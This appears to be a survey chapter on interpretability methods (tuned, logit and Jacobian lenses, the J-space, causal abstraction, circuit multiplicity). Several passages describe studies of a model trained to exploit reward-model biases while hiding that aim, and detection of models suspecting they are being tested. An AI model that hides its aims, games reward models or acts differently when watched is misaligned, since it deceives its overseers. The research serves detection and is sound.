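softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ, but not the model, to make the readout match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. In the example, training would make A_ℓ swap the two coordinates. The predictions then tend to converge smoothly from layer to layer, with lower perplexity at each.

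The tuned lens is a trained probe, so it may show the final answer at a layer where the model has not yet computed it, because the probe has learned to guess the answer from the information there. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic. In roughly the first third of the layers, the learned table did almost nothing, and without the constants the tuned lens gave nearly the same readouts as the logit lens. The constants are the same for every input, so the tuned lens's better predictions in those layers did not come from the text the model was reading.

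### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues wanted to know which words a vector disposes the model to say, now or later in the text. They replaced the later layers with an average of their effect. A Jacobian is a table of rates that records how much each coordinate of one vector changes when each coordinate of another changes slightly. For each layer they computed

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

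Here t is the position of the change, t′ is the same position or any later one, and E is the average over positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. The readout is

softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ left every vector unchanged, the J-lens would be the same as the logit lens. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is one token's direction at layer ℓ, called that token's J-lens vector.

Averaging over many contexts separates what a direction stands for from how the model uses it in a particular context. Suppose a direction stands for spiders, and we increase it slightly in ten contexts. In eight of them, this raises the logit of "spider" by 1 somewhere in the text that follows. In another, a question about how many legs a spider has, it raises the logit of "8" by 4. In the last, it has no effect. The averages are 0.8 for "spider" and 0.4 for "8", so the lens labels the direction "spider". A Jacobian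 computed only on the question about legs would have given the label "8".

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the model's middle layers, the Jacobian lens (J-lens) shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses it, they swapped the amounts of the activation that lay along the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", leaving the rest unchanged. If those vectors were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), an activation of (3, 0.5, 2) would become (0.5, 3, 2). After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

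On 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, such exchanges produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Exchanging the middle step took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the answers directly, by a median of about 17%. This suggests that the model still had to work out the answer from the middle step, and that the exchanges did not work merely because the vector for "spider" already contained some "8".

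The three lenses gave different readouts on a question whose answer is "red" and for which the model first has to identify Mars:

| Lens | What stands in for the later layers | Readout from earlier to later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | nothing | word fragments such as "vah", then "Mars", then "red" |
| Tuned | a correction trained to match the output | "red" from layer 38 on |
| Jacobian | their average linear effect | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

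Gurnee and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth. On all six sets of prompts with known middle steps, the Jacobian lens found those steps most reliably, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets. The tuned lens came last. The Jacobian lens was designed to show middle steps, so this comparison suits it. The tuned lens was best at predicting the model's next token, and the Jacobian lens was worst.

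A more independent test used a model whose hidden aim the researchers already knew. Other researchers had trained it to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers in training, and to hide this aim. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 at the start of its responses, even to questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim, and the logit lens showed neither word in the trained model.

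### The J-space

A layer has more J-lens vectors than dimensions, so there are many ways to write the same activation as a sum of them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only sparse combinations with no negative amounts. The J-space of a layer is the set of all vectors of the form

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ, with every a ≥ 0

where v₁ to vₖ are any k of the J-lens vectors, and k is usually 25 or less.

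If activations have two dimensions, the J-lens vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and k = 1, the J-space is three rays from the origin. The J-space component of the activation (1, 0.2) is the closest point on those rays, (1, 0), which leaves a remainder of (0, 0.2). If k were 2, the activation (1, 1) could be written in more than one way, like the blue square in a sparse autoencoder. The entries in the J-lens dictionary are already labeled, but they are limited to the model's vocabulary.

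Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-space component explained 10% or less of the variance in activations in every layer they measured, after subtracting what the same number of random directions could explain. Yet when they swapped one concept for another along different parts of its representation, the J-space part produced most of the effect in two experiments. In one, the model selected an item in a category, such as a sport, before naming it. In the other, it answered questions that required an unstated middle step.

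| Part exchanged | New item among the model's top five words | Answer follows the new middle step |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space component made up 6–7% of the concept's variance in the naming task and about 10–15% in the questions. The naming result follows partly from the method, since the lens selects directions by their effect on words. The result for middle steps is more informative, because the model never outputs the concept the researchers swap. The last row indicates that the remainder acted mainly by changing the J-space in later layers.

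### The layers where it works

In the first third of the network, the Jacobian lens shows mostly noise. From about layer 38 to layer 92, it shows concepts that persist over several tokens, and after that it shows the next word the model will produce. This three-band division resembles the proposed stages of inference. But most of the measurements supporting it come from the lens, so the early layers might hold concepts in a form that the lens cannot detect.

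Gurnee and colleagues therefore added a test that does not need the lens. They replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the mixture. From around layer 38, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched sharply between them. Something seems to change near that layer, but a finer measurement shows the switch becoming sharper over roughly layers 21 to 42, so the change is less abrupt than a boundary at a single layer would be.

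### How many concepts fit

Within the band, about 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at one position, meaning that each improves the reconstruction more than a random direction would. These vectors do not correspond to 25 separate ideas. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were among the top 25 at one or more layers in the band, and only one or two at a single layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all 80 were present after the first few, including animals it had not yet reached. The model was apparently representing the category, which the lens can show only as a set of animal names.

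Gurnee and colleagues took the idea of a small shared store from global workspace theory. In that theory, the brain makes a few selected items available to many otherwise separate processes. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, questioned the figure of 25 vectors. Human working memory holds three or four items by most estimates, and they suspected that many of the 25 were facets of one object or scene. The list experiment, which they say was added after their first draft, supports their view.

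Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether two tasks would compete for room. They had the model copy a sentence while thinking about both citrus fruits and either farm animals or the value of 3² − 2. Words for fruits and animals appeared at the same token about as often as chance would predict. Words for fruits and the answer to the calculation rarely did. When one was present, so was the other in 9% of cases, compared with 29% in a control. The answer reached the top five words somewhere in 95% of trials when the calculation was the only thing the model had to think about, and in 72% when it also had to think about fruits. The limit therefore depends on what the model does with the concepts as well as on their number. Dehaene and Naccache consider it still unclear whether this limit resembles the human one.

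Whether any of this bears on consciousness is a separate, disputed question, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on subjective experience.

### How widely other parts read and write it

A shared store is useful only if many parts of the network can read it. Gurnee and colleagues sent single directions into the next MLP layer and compared the length of the output vectors with the length that random directions produced. For J-lens vectors, the ratio rose from about 1 in the early layers to about 10 within the band, while for the directions that single neurons write, it stayed near 1.

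They also compared neurons' weights with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, which they sorted into six equally large groups by how closely the features aligned with a few J-lens vectors. In the early part of the band, up to 42% of neurons had input weights that best matched a feature in the most aligned group, compared with 6% for the least aligned group. An even spread would have given each group about 17%. Output weights showed the same pattern, but it peaked later in the band.

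Some of this strength may result from how the vectors are made. A J-lens vector comes from the average response of all later layers, so it tends to point in directions those layers respond to strongly. The test with single directions is also artificial, since an MLP layer normally receives many directions at once.

Attention heads provide more direct evidence. Gurnee and colleagues switched off the 1% of heads in the band that copied J-lens vectors most strongly and faithfully. In the most affected layers, 67% of the top 25 lens words stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% after switching off equally many random heads. The model's most likely next word changed at only 5% of positions (2% with random heads). But when the researchers planted a concept in the activations and asked the model whether it had noticed an implanted thought, it named the concept 54% of the time with the heads on and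 9% with them off.

Many processes should also be able to use the same vector. Exchanging France's vector for China's changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, however, such exchanges worked in only 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. The 76 successes included 42 of 48 trials for countries and none of 48 for number words. Either the model handles small numbers elsewhere, or it represents them along different directions from the number words.

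Dehaene and Naccache compare the wide connections to the long-range neurons that their theory assigns to the workspace. They point out that, unlike that workspace, the J-space has no neurons of its own. Its directions use the same units that carry everything else, so a researcher cannot isolate it by choosing units.

### What fails without it

Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token position over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for words that the model was about to output, so that they would disrupt its reasoning rather than its output. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on the questions with a middle step fell almost to zero. Performance hardly changed on multiple-choice knowledge questions, judgements of grammar and sentiment, and finding an answer in a passage. It fell well below that of the intact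 Haiku 4.5 on analogies, summaries, translation, sonnets and decoding a simple cipher. With the J-space suppressed, the model did much better on school mathematics problems if it could write out its steps, perhaps because the intermediate results were then in the text.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict whether a new task will depend on the J-space. Anthropic's plain-language summary lists recalling simple facts among the things that do not involve it. That fits the multiple-choice results, but scores on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions without answer choices, fell below those of Haiku 4.5.

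A more targeted experiment shows the model using the same information through two routes. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. An experiment on line lengths gave a similar result. When the model had to state the length of a line, the character count appeared in the J-space, and swapping the number there changed its answer from 46 to 65. No count appeared when the model only had to continue a text with line breaks in the right places, and swapping numbers in the J-space did not move the breaks.

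### A shared channel that is not a cut

The J-space is narrow, but unlike the bottlenecks in the survey by Gilpin and colleagues, it is only part of the stream at each position. Other information bypasses it, including whatever kept the model writing in Spanish. The 64 middle channels of a ResNet block are also narrow and bypassed, but the architecture fixes those channels, while the J-space arises in training and its boundary depends on the method used to find it.

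The J-space has many dimensions, since the J-lens vectors within the band together span most of the stream, but only a limited number of these vectors are active at once. A description of the J-space can therefore be short and still help explain a deliberate answer. However, a researcher who finds nothing suspicious in the J-space cannot conclude that the layer contains nothing suspicious. Gurnee and colleagues make the same point about harmful behaviour so well practised that it no longer needs the J-space.

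### Limits of the word lists

The lens can only show concepts as single tokens, so "blackmail" appears as "black" and "prompt injection" as two separate words. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the three are related. Even within the band, some lists make no sense, and nobody has measured how often this happens.

Gurnee and colleagues tried to extend the vocabulary with a template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that stop just before the word would occur. The average activation where these passages end, adjusted for what is typical of all the words, gives a direction for the word. This works about equally well for words of one to four tokens, whereas the Jacobian lens gets much worse as words get longer. However, the template lens sometimes jumps ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and it requires a few hundred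 model runs per word.

All the main figures come from Anthropic's own models, whose weights are not public. Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, according to the introduction to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. Hugging Face's tutorial *J-Space* is also meant to reproduce a small example on an open model. Anthropic has released code for the lens, and the website Neuronpedia hosts readouts for open models, so outsiders can test the claims about layers and capacity on other networks.

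### Descriptions in free text

Other methods produce whole phrases or sentences. Some insert an activation into a prompt and have the model itself describe it, and others train a second model to answer questions about activations. A natural-language autoencoder consists of two models trained together. The first describes an activation in text, and the second reconstructs the activation from that text alone, so the text is a bottleneck in the strict sense.

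An accurate reconstruction does not prove that the text is true. The two models could develop a private code in which "a grey horse" stands for a line of 46 characters. The reconstruction would still be good, but the text would mislead a human reader.

The oracle lens, which Gurnee and colleagues built for Haiku 4.5, leaves less room for such codes. They trained a model to turn phrases into template-lens directions and froze it before training a second model, the oracle, to propose phrases whose directions add up to a given activation. On new transcripts, the phrases explained 31% of the variance in the activations, once the activations were rescaled to vary equally in all directions. Gurnee and colleagues note that natural-language autoencoders reconstruct considerably more. On code with a bug, the oracle produced "delete keys while iterating", which identifies the mistake. At most positions,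 though, its phrases continue the text. Comments on the situation appear mainly at line breaks, full stops and similar places, where continuations sampled from Haiku 4.5 contained no such comments.

Researchers used natural-language autoencoders to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested, and checked the descriptions in three ways. They pushed the model's activations towards or away from the idea of a test, rewrote test prompts to look like ordinary use, and compared tests with real conversations. Gurnee and colleagues repeated these checks with a score based on the lens words "fictional" and "simulation". Pushing the activations moved the score in the expected direction on all six sets of tests, and the rewritten prompts lowered it on all eleven sets, significantly on eight. The two methods also tended to agree on single positions. A position flagged by the autoencoder had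 a higher lens score than an unflagged one in about 85% of comparisons. These checks support the descriptions overall but do not verify any particular sentence.

In another comparison, an automated investigator judged 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was representing in six transcripts. The investigator did about as well with the Jacobian lens as with the autoencoder on four transcripts, and worse on two. In one of those two, the model had answered an English message in Russian, and the claim was that the model represented the user as Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. The autoencoder's descriptions supported this claim, but the lens showed no Russian words that early. The answer key came from the autoencoder's findings, so the comparison cannot show whether the lens missed something or the autoencoder's descriptions were false.

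## How to judge between ways of dividing a network, 2024 to 2026

Researchers can describe the same computation by its layers, heads, neurons, learned features or weight components, so they need a way to choose between these descriptions. Gilpin and colleagues judged explanations by how interpretable and how complete they are. An explanation is interpretable if a person can follow it and its terms mean something to that person. It is more complete if it lets people predict the network's behaviour in more situations. A printout of every parameter and operation would be perfectly complete, but nobody could follow it.

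Explanations usually become harder to understand as they become more complete. Gilpin and colleagues therefore recommended comparing methods along the whole curve from the simplest description to the most detailed. Suppose one division of a network reproduces 80% of a behaviour with 5 parts and 85% with 50, while another reproduces 60% with 5 parts and 99% with 50. The first gives the better summary, but the second gives the better detailed account, which a comparison at 5 parts alone would miss. They also cited a warning that people rate simple explanations more highly, so a method tuned to their ratings may become persuasive without being accurate.

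### Parts that interact weakly

These two scales rank finished explanations but don't show where to draw the boundaries between parts. In 1962, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon proposed a general answer, which he called near-decomposability. *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2012) gives his two conditions: each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run. A house roughly meets both conditions, because air mixes quickly within a room while heat passes slowly through the walls. To predict one room's temperature tomorrow, we need the average temperature next door but not the location of every warm spot.

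The same idea can guide the grouping of units. Suppose units 1 and 2 interact with strength 10, units 3 and 4 do too, and the other four pairs interact with strength 1. Grouping 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 puts a total strength of 20 inside the groups and 4 between them. Grouping 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 puts only 2 inside and 22 between, so studying either group alone would explain little.

A trained network may not have parts like these. The 2012 article suggests that natural selection produced them in brains, but engineers train networks only to reduce a loss. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) argues that training may favour them anyway. A network has degeneracy if its weights can change in some ways without affecting the loss. Interactions between modules can remove some of this freedom, so a network whose modules don't interact has more of it and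 effectively uses fewer parameters, which training tends to favour. The article acknowledges that the argument could fail if modularity raises the effective number of parameters for some other reason, or if real networks have no modular solutions with a low loss.

Yosinski and colleagues found that neighbouring layers co-adapt, which makes them poor candidates for nearly independent parts. Such parts could exist elsewhere, for example in groups of weights that cross several layers.

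### Measuring what passes through a part

Mueller and colleagues compare parts of a network by treating each as a mediator, which carries the influence of an input to the output. They measure each part's indirect effect, which is the change in the output when a researcher ablates that part.

Suppose a language model's preference for "does" over "do" is m = 2z + x, where x is 1 for a singular subject and 0 for a plural one, and the part under test computes z = 3x. For a singular subject, z is 3 and m is 7. For a plural one, both are 0, so the total effect of changing the subject is 7. If a researcher keeps the singular subject but forces z to 0, m falls to 1, so the indirect effect is 7 − 1 = 6. The remaining 1 is the direct effect, which reaches the output without passing through z. The two effects add up to the total because this example is linear, but they may not in a real network.

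The table follows the comparison by Mueller and colleagues. The counts for GPT-2 small come from its architecture.

| Part | What it consists of | Number in GPT-2 small | How researchers search | Native to the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | a whole vector at each position | 12 | test each one | yes |
| Attention head | one head's output vector | 144 | test each one | yes |
| Neuron | one number | 36,864 in the MLP layers | test each one, or estimate with gradients | yes |
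| Group of neurons | several numbers | 2³⁰⁷² in one MLP layer | shortcuts, such as adding one neuron at a time | yes |
| Subspace | several weighted sums of neurons | unlimited | train a search, usually for a variable chosen beforehand | no |
| Direction | one weighted sum of neurons | unlimited | train a probe or an autoencoder | no |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that the best kind of part to study depends on the goal. Someone who only wants to locate a behaviour can test layers, heads or neurons one by one. Someone with a clear hypothesis about the steps of a computation can search for a subspace that matches each step. For someone without one, they recommend starting with directions found by an unsupervised method such as a sparse autoencoder.

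A slightly wrong hypothesis can still appear to succeed. Mueller and colleagues recount that researchers first looked for representations of black and white pieces in a network trained on the board game Othello. A later study found that the network represented the board as "my pieces" and "my opponent's pieces", so the label for each colour switched every turn.

Comparing parts also requires an agreed measure of success. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers use "faithfulness" to mean either matching everything the full model does, including its mistakes, or preserving only what helps it do the task. In the GPT-2 name circuit, the negative name movers lower the score of the correct name. A circuit meant to match the full model should include them, but leaving them out could improve a circuit judged only on how well it does the task.

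### When an algorithm describes a network

A list of important parts is not yet an account of what they compute together. Causal abstraction is a way of testing such an account. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define a causal model as a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. A simple causal model describes a network if matching changes to the two always have matching results:

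τ(network after change i) = simple model after change ω(i)

Here τ maps the network's state to values of the simple model's variables, and ω maps a change to the network to a change to the simple model.

A simplified version of their example has four inputs, each 0 or 1. The proposed algorithm has three steps. B₁ records whether x₁ equals x₂, B₂ records whether x₃ equals x₄, and the output C records whether B₁ equals B₂. The network computes

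h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

y = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄) + ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)

In the translation, B₁ is true if h₁ = h₂, B₂ is true if h₃ = h₄, and C is true if y = 0.

For the input 0010, the hidden units are (0, 0, 1, 0) and y is 1, so B₁ is true while B₂ and C are false. Running the network on 0100 gives h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1. Copying these two values into the first run changes the hidden units to (0, 1, 1, 0) and y to 0, so C is true. The algorithm gives the same result because B₁ and B₂ are now both false. If the translation had assigned B₁ to h₁ alone, copying the value of h₁ would have changed nothing, and the test would have failed.

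In an interchange intervention, researchers replace some of a network's activations on one input with those from another input. They make the corresponding swap in an algorithm proposed to describe the network, and score the description by the share of swaps after which the two outputs match. Unlike a probe, this test requires the network to use the information as the algorithm does.

Geiger and colleagues also show that choosing different variables can change the causal explanation. In another model of the same task, D₁ records whether the first pair matches, D₂ records the final answer, and the output copies D₂. Changing D₁ has no effect on the output, whereas changing B₁ in the first model reverses it. Each model's variables exactly determine the other's, but changing B₁ alone corresponds to changing D₁ and D₂ together, so the models differ in what counts as a single change.

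### Several descriptions can pass the same test

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested whether the usual criteria lead to a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could try every sub-network as an explanation.

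Researchers found 85 circuits that reproduced XOR perfectly. On average, they found 535.8 ways to interpret the units in each circuit as logic gates, or 45,543 in all. For example, suppose a unit outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. With a threshold between 0 and 1 it computes "or", and with one between 1 and 2 it computes "and". Choosing one of these interpretations limits how the later units can be interpreted.

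Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for it in the network. They listed 56 formulas for XOR and tried two of them by hand. They found 159 placements in the network that passed every interchange intervention, including at least one for each of the two formulas.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Training a network to compute up to four functions at once reduced the number but did not make the explanation unique.

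XOR has only four basic inputs, so the test can easily miss a wrong explanation. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their small networks differ greatly from language models, but they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses an even smaller example to show one cause of the problem and a partial remedy. Two parts, A and B, each copy an input X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The table shows the output when a researcher keeps only some of the parts and sets the rest to 0.

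| Parts kept | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 1, A forced to 0 | X = 1, B forced to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (full network) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On ordinary inputs, A alone and B alone both match the full network. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle the choice between them, because they are the same size. When single parts are forced to other values, only the circuit with both A and B matches the full network in every column. A researcher who hasn't run those tests should report that either path is enough, rather than naming one of them.

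Similar results have since appeared in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that, in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, changing the inputs but not the task produced circuits with different structures but interchangeable functions. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative groups were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high, so uniqueness may vary between questions even in the same model.

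If the circuits are interchangeable, researchers may be wrong to treat them as rivals. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which measures how claims about circuits change with reasonable choices of analysis, calls this the strongest objection to its own design, because the changes might show only which of several equivalent circuits a method happened to find. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) takes up this idea by comparing families of circuits that implement an interpretation, instead of individual circuits. That helps when the circuits share an algorithm, but it doesn't help researchers choose between algorithms that truly conflict.

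### Mappings that can fit anything

In the example with four inputs, each variable of the algorithm had its own set of neurons. Researchers typically consider it too strict to require this of real networks, as *Parasite Features* (2026) notes, because a concept can be spread over many neurons. A common alternative, distributed alignment search, first trains a rotation of the layer's activations and then exchanges coordinates in the rotated space. The definition of causal abstraction also allows more complex mappings if they are reversible.

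Sutter, Minder and colleagues (*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, 2025) proved that, without further limits on the mapping, almost any algorithm for a task can be mapped onto any network that solves it. They mainly assume that different inputs always give different activations at each layer, and that some activation at each layer can produce any required output. The network must also have enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps.

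A mapping can then work like a lookup table. It identifies the input from the activations and assigns the algorithm's variables the values they should have for that input. After an exchange, it converts the new values into an activation that makes the later layers give the required answer. The exchange succeeds even if the network never computed those variables.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings. On a task like the four-input example, but with vectors in place of digits, rotations fitted the expected algorithm well in the early layers but much less well in the third. More flexible mappings fitted it almost perfectly in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the mapping. With the most complex mapping, even a network with random weights matched the algorithm in over 80% of exchanges.

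The test was repeated on the task of finding the right name, using language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order in which the names appeared. Flexible mappings fit perfectly (100%) even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Rotations, which are simpler mappings, came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model. An accurate mapping is therefore poor evidence by itself that a model uses the algorithm, but the simplest mapping that works may show something about what training has changed.

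The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists, but not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues compare this to extreme overfitting. One of the algorithms they tried, which copies the first input before computing the answer, stayed near 50% with every mapping. They think their mappings were too small to fit it.

Philosophers met the same difficulty long before deep learning. As Geiger and colleagues recount, early theories held that a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping matches its states to the computation's, but critics argued that such mappings are too easy to find. Geiger and colleagues argue that the question of which mappings to allow is best explored together with generalisation and prediction. Sutter and colleagues had already scored their mappings on examples left out of training, so generalisation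 would need a harder test, such as new kinds of sentence.

Another remedy is to restrict mappings to rotations, but this assumes that networks store information linearly. If they don't, the test will miss some of their variables. Researchers have also disagreed about whether probes should be simple or powerful, and Sutter and colleagues consider that dispute unresolved too.

### Treating the part as a hypothesis

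Hu and colleagues respond to these difficulties with five principles for moving from an observation to a claim about a mechanism, and a sixth, numbered zero, that applies to the other five.

| Principle | What the researcher should establish | An example they give |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | how far the result depends on the method of measurement | the apparent importance of a part varies with the replacement value used to test it |
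| 1 | whether the chosen kind of part fits the behaviour | in the prefrontal cortex, groups of cells still carry information about a task after researchers exclude the selective cells |
| 2 | whether the network uses the information it represents | many human visual areas carry information about categories, but only some predict how people categorise |
| 3 | what a part does, beyond whether it matters | silencing a song area in zebra finches disrupts singing at once, but the birds recover from permanent damage to it |
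| 4 | how the roles of several parts depend on one another | the two halves of a mouse's brain can each maintain a planned movement |
| 5 | what stays the same across conditions, and whether that calls for a different kind of part | in language models, algorithms can persist while the components that carry them out change |

The mouse experiment shows how the choice of interventions can separate rival accounts. Before a planned movement, cells in both halves of one motor area become active. Each half might maintain this activity alone, both might maintain it as backups, or each might need the other. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. This supports the view that the halves are partly redundant and that each can restore the other. Silencing only one half could not have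 shown this, just as removing one name mover in GPT-2 would not have revealed all its backup heads.

Hu and colleagues take their general lesson from the history of neuroscience, in which each new approach also changed the question. Researchers first explained object recognition by single selective cells, such as cells that respond to faces, and asked what each cell responds to. Later work on population coding asked how groups of cells jointly carry and organise information. More recent work asks how a population's activity, and the information in it, changes over time, how other brain areas read it, and how it affects behaviour.

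Work on image networks began similarly, with detectors for single concepts, and then turned to directions and interactions between parts. The parallel is useful as a warning, but it doesn't prove that populations are the right parts for artificial networks, where some single units clearly affect the output. The proposal also contains no new experiments and no rule for when to stop looking for a better kind of part.

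### Roles and fillers as parts

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) argue for a kind of part that none of the earlier methods looked for. They start by pointing out that treating an activation as a sum of concepts leaves out how the concepts are related. If "cats" is (1, 2) and "dogs" is (3, 1), the two add up to (4, 3) in both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats".

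Their solution separates an element, called a filler, from its position, called a role. Let the role of subject be (1, 0) and that of object be (0, 1). Multiplying each number in the filler by each number in its role gives a small table, and adding the tables represents the sentence. (The verb is left out here.)

| Sentence | Subject's table | Object's table | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | rows (1, 0) and (2, 0) | rows (0, 3) and (0, 1) | rows (1, 3) and (2, 1) |
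| Dogs chase cats | rows (3, 0) and (1, 0) | rows (0, 1) and (0, 2) | rows (3, 1) and (1, 2) |

The first column of the sum is the subject and the second is the object, so the two sentences no longer look alike. In general, the representation is

E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

where f and r are the vectors for fillers and roles, ⊗ is the multiplication just described, and W and b turn the table into a vector of the right size.

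To test the idea, McCoy and colleagues trained f, r, W and b to imitate a network's own vectors, then inserted the imitation into the network and checked whether its behaviour changed. They report that it changed little or not at all in small networks that manipulated lists and in seven language models. They studied one language model in detail on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. They also edited the vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the model behaved as if the lawyer were clever.

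If they are right, a list of separate directions is an inefficient description. Describing 1,000 words in 3 roles would require 3,000 vectors if every combination had its own direction, but only 1,003 if each word and each role had its own vector. The method also worked for combinations missing from its training data, such as "scientist" as a subject, which suggests that the model builds combinations in a regular way instead of storing each one.

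Because the mapping W is simple, the criticism by Sutter and colleagues applies less to these results than it would to results from a flexible mapping. However, the researcher has to propose the roles, and a good fit for one set of roles does not rule out another. The tasks also come from fields that people have long described with symbols, so success on them does not show that fillers and roles are the best parts for explaining how a network represents the texture of fur or the tone of a sentence.

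### One correct division or many

Researchers who search for weight components assume that a network has definite mechanisms to find, whereas Mueller and colleagues choose how to divide a network according to their purpose. Some of this disagreement disappears once researchers state what they want to explain. For example, a description of a layer and a description of its snow detector can both be true, because they answer different questions.

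That does not resolve the conflicts that Méloux and colleagues found, because their conflicting explanations were of the same type and covered the same behaviour of the same network. Méloux and colleagues suggest either adopting stricter criteria or accepting any explanation that allows prediction and control. They mention a precedent for the second choice in classical mechanics, where two formulations posit different underlying entities but give identical predictions.

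A dispute over distributed alignment search shows why that choice matters. Critics argued that its interventions can activate pathways that are dormant in normal use, so the resulting explanation misdescribes the network. Defenders replied, among other things, that people can still use the explanation to predict and change the network's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues point out that the two sides wanted different things from an explanation.

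More tests can rule out more explanations, as the example with A and B shows. If two descriptions predict different results for some intervention, researchers can find out which is wrong. If they agree on every possible intervention, researchers can only choose the more convenient one. In practice, researchers test a small fraction of the possible interventions, so they often can't tell whether two descriptions would agree on the rest. How much this matters depends on what the description is used for. In the example, a person who only wants to predict the output can rely on A or B, but a person who wants to prevent it has to find both.
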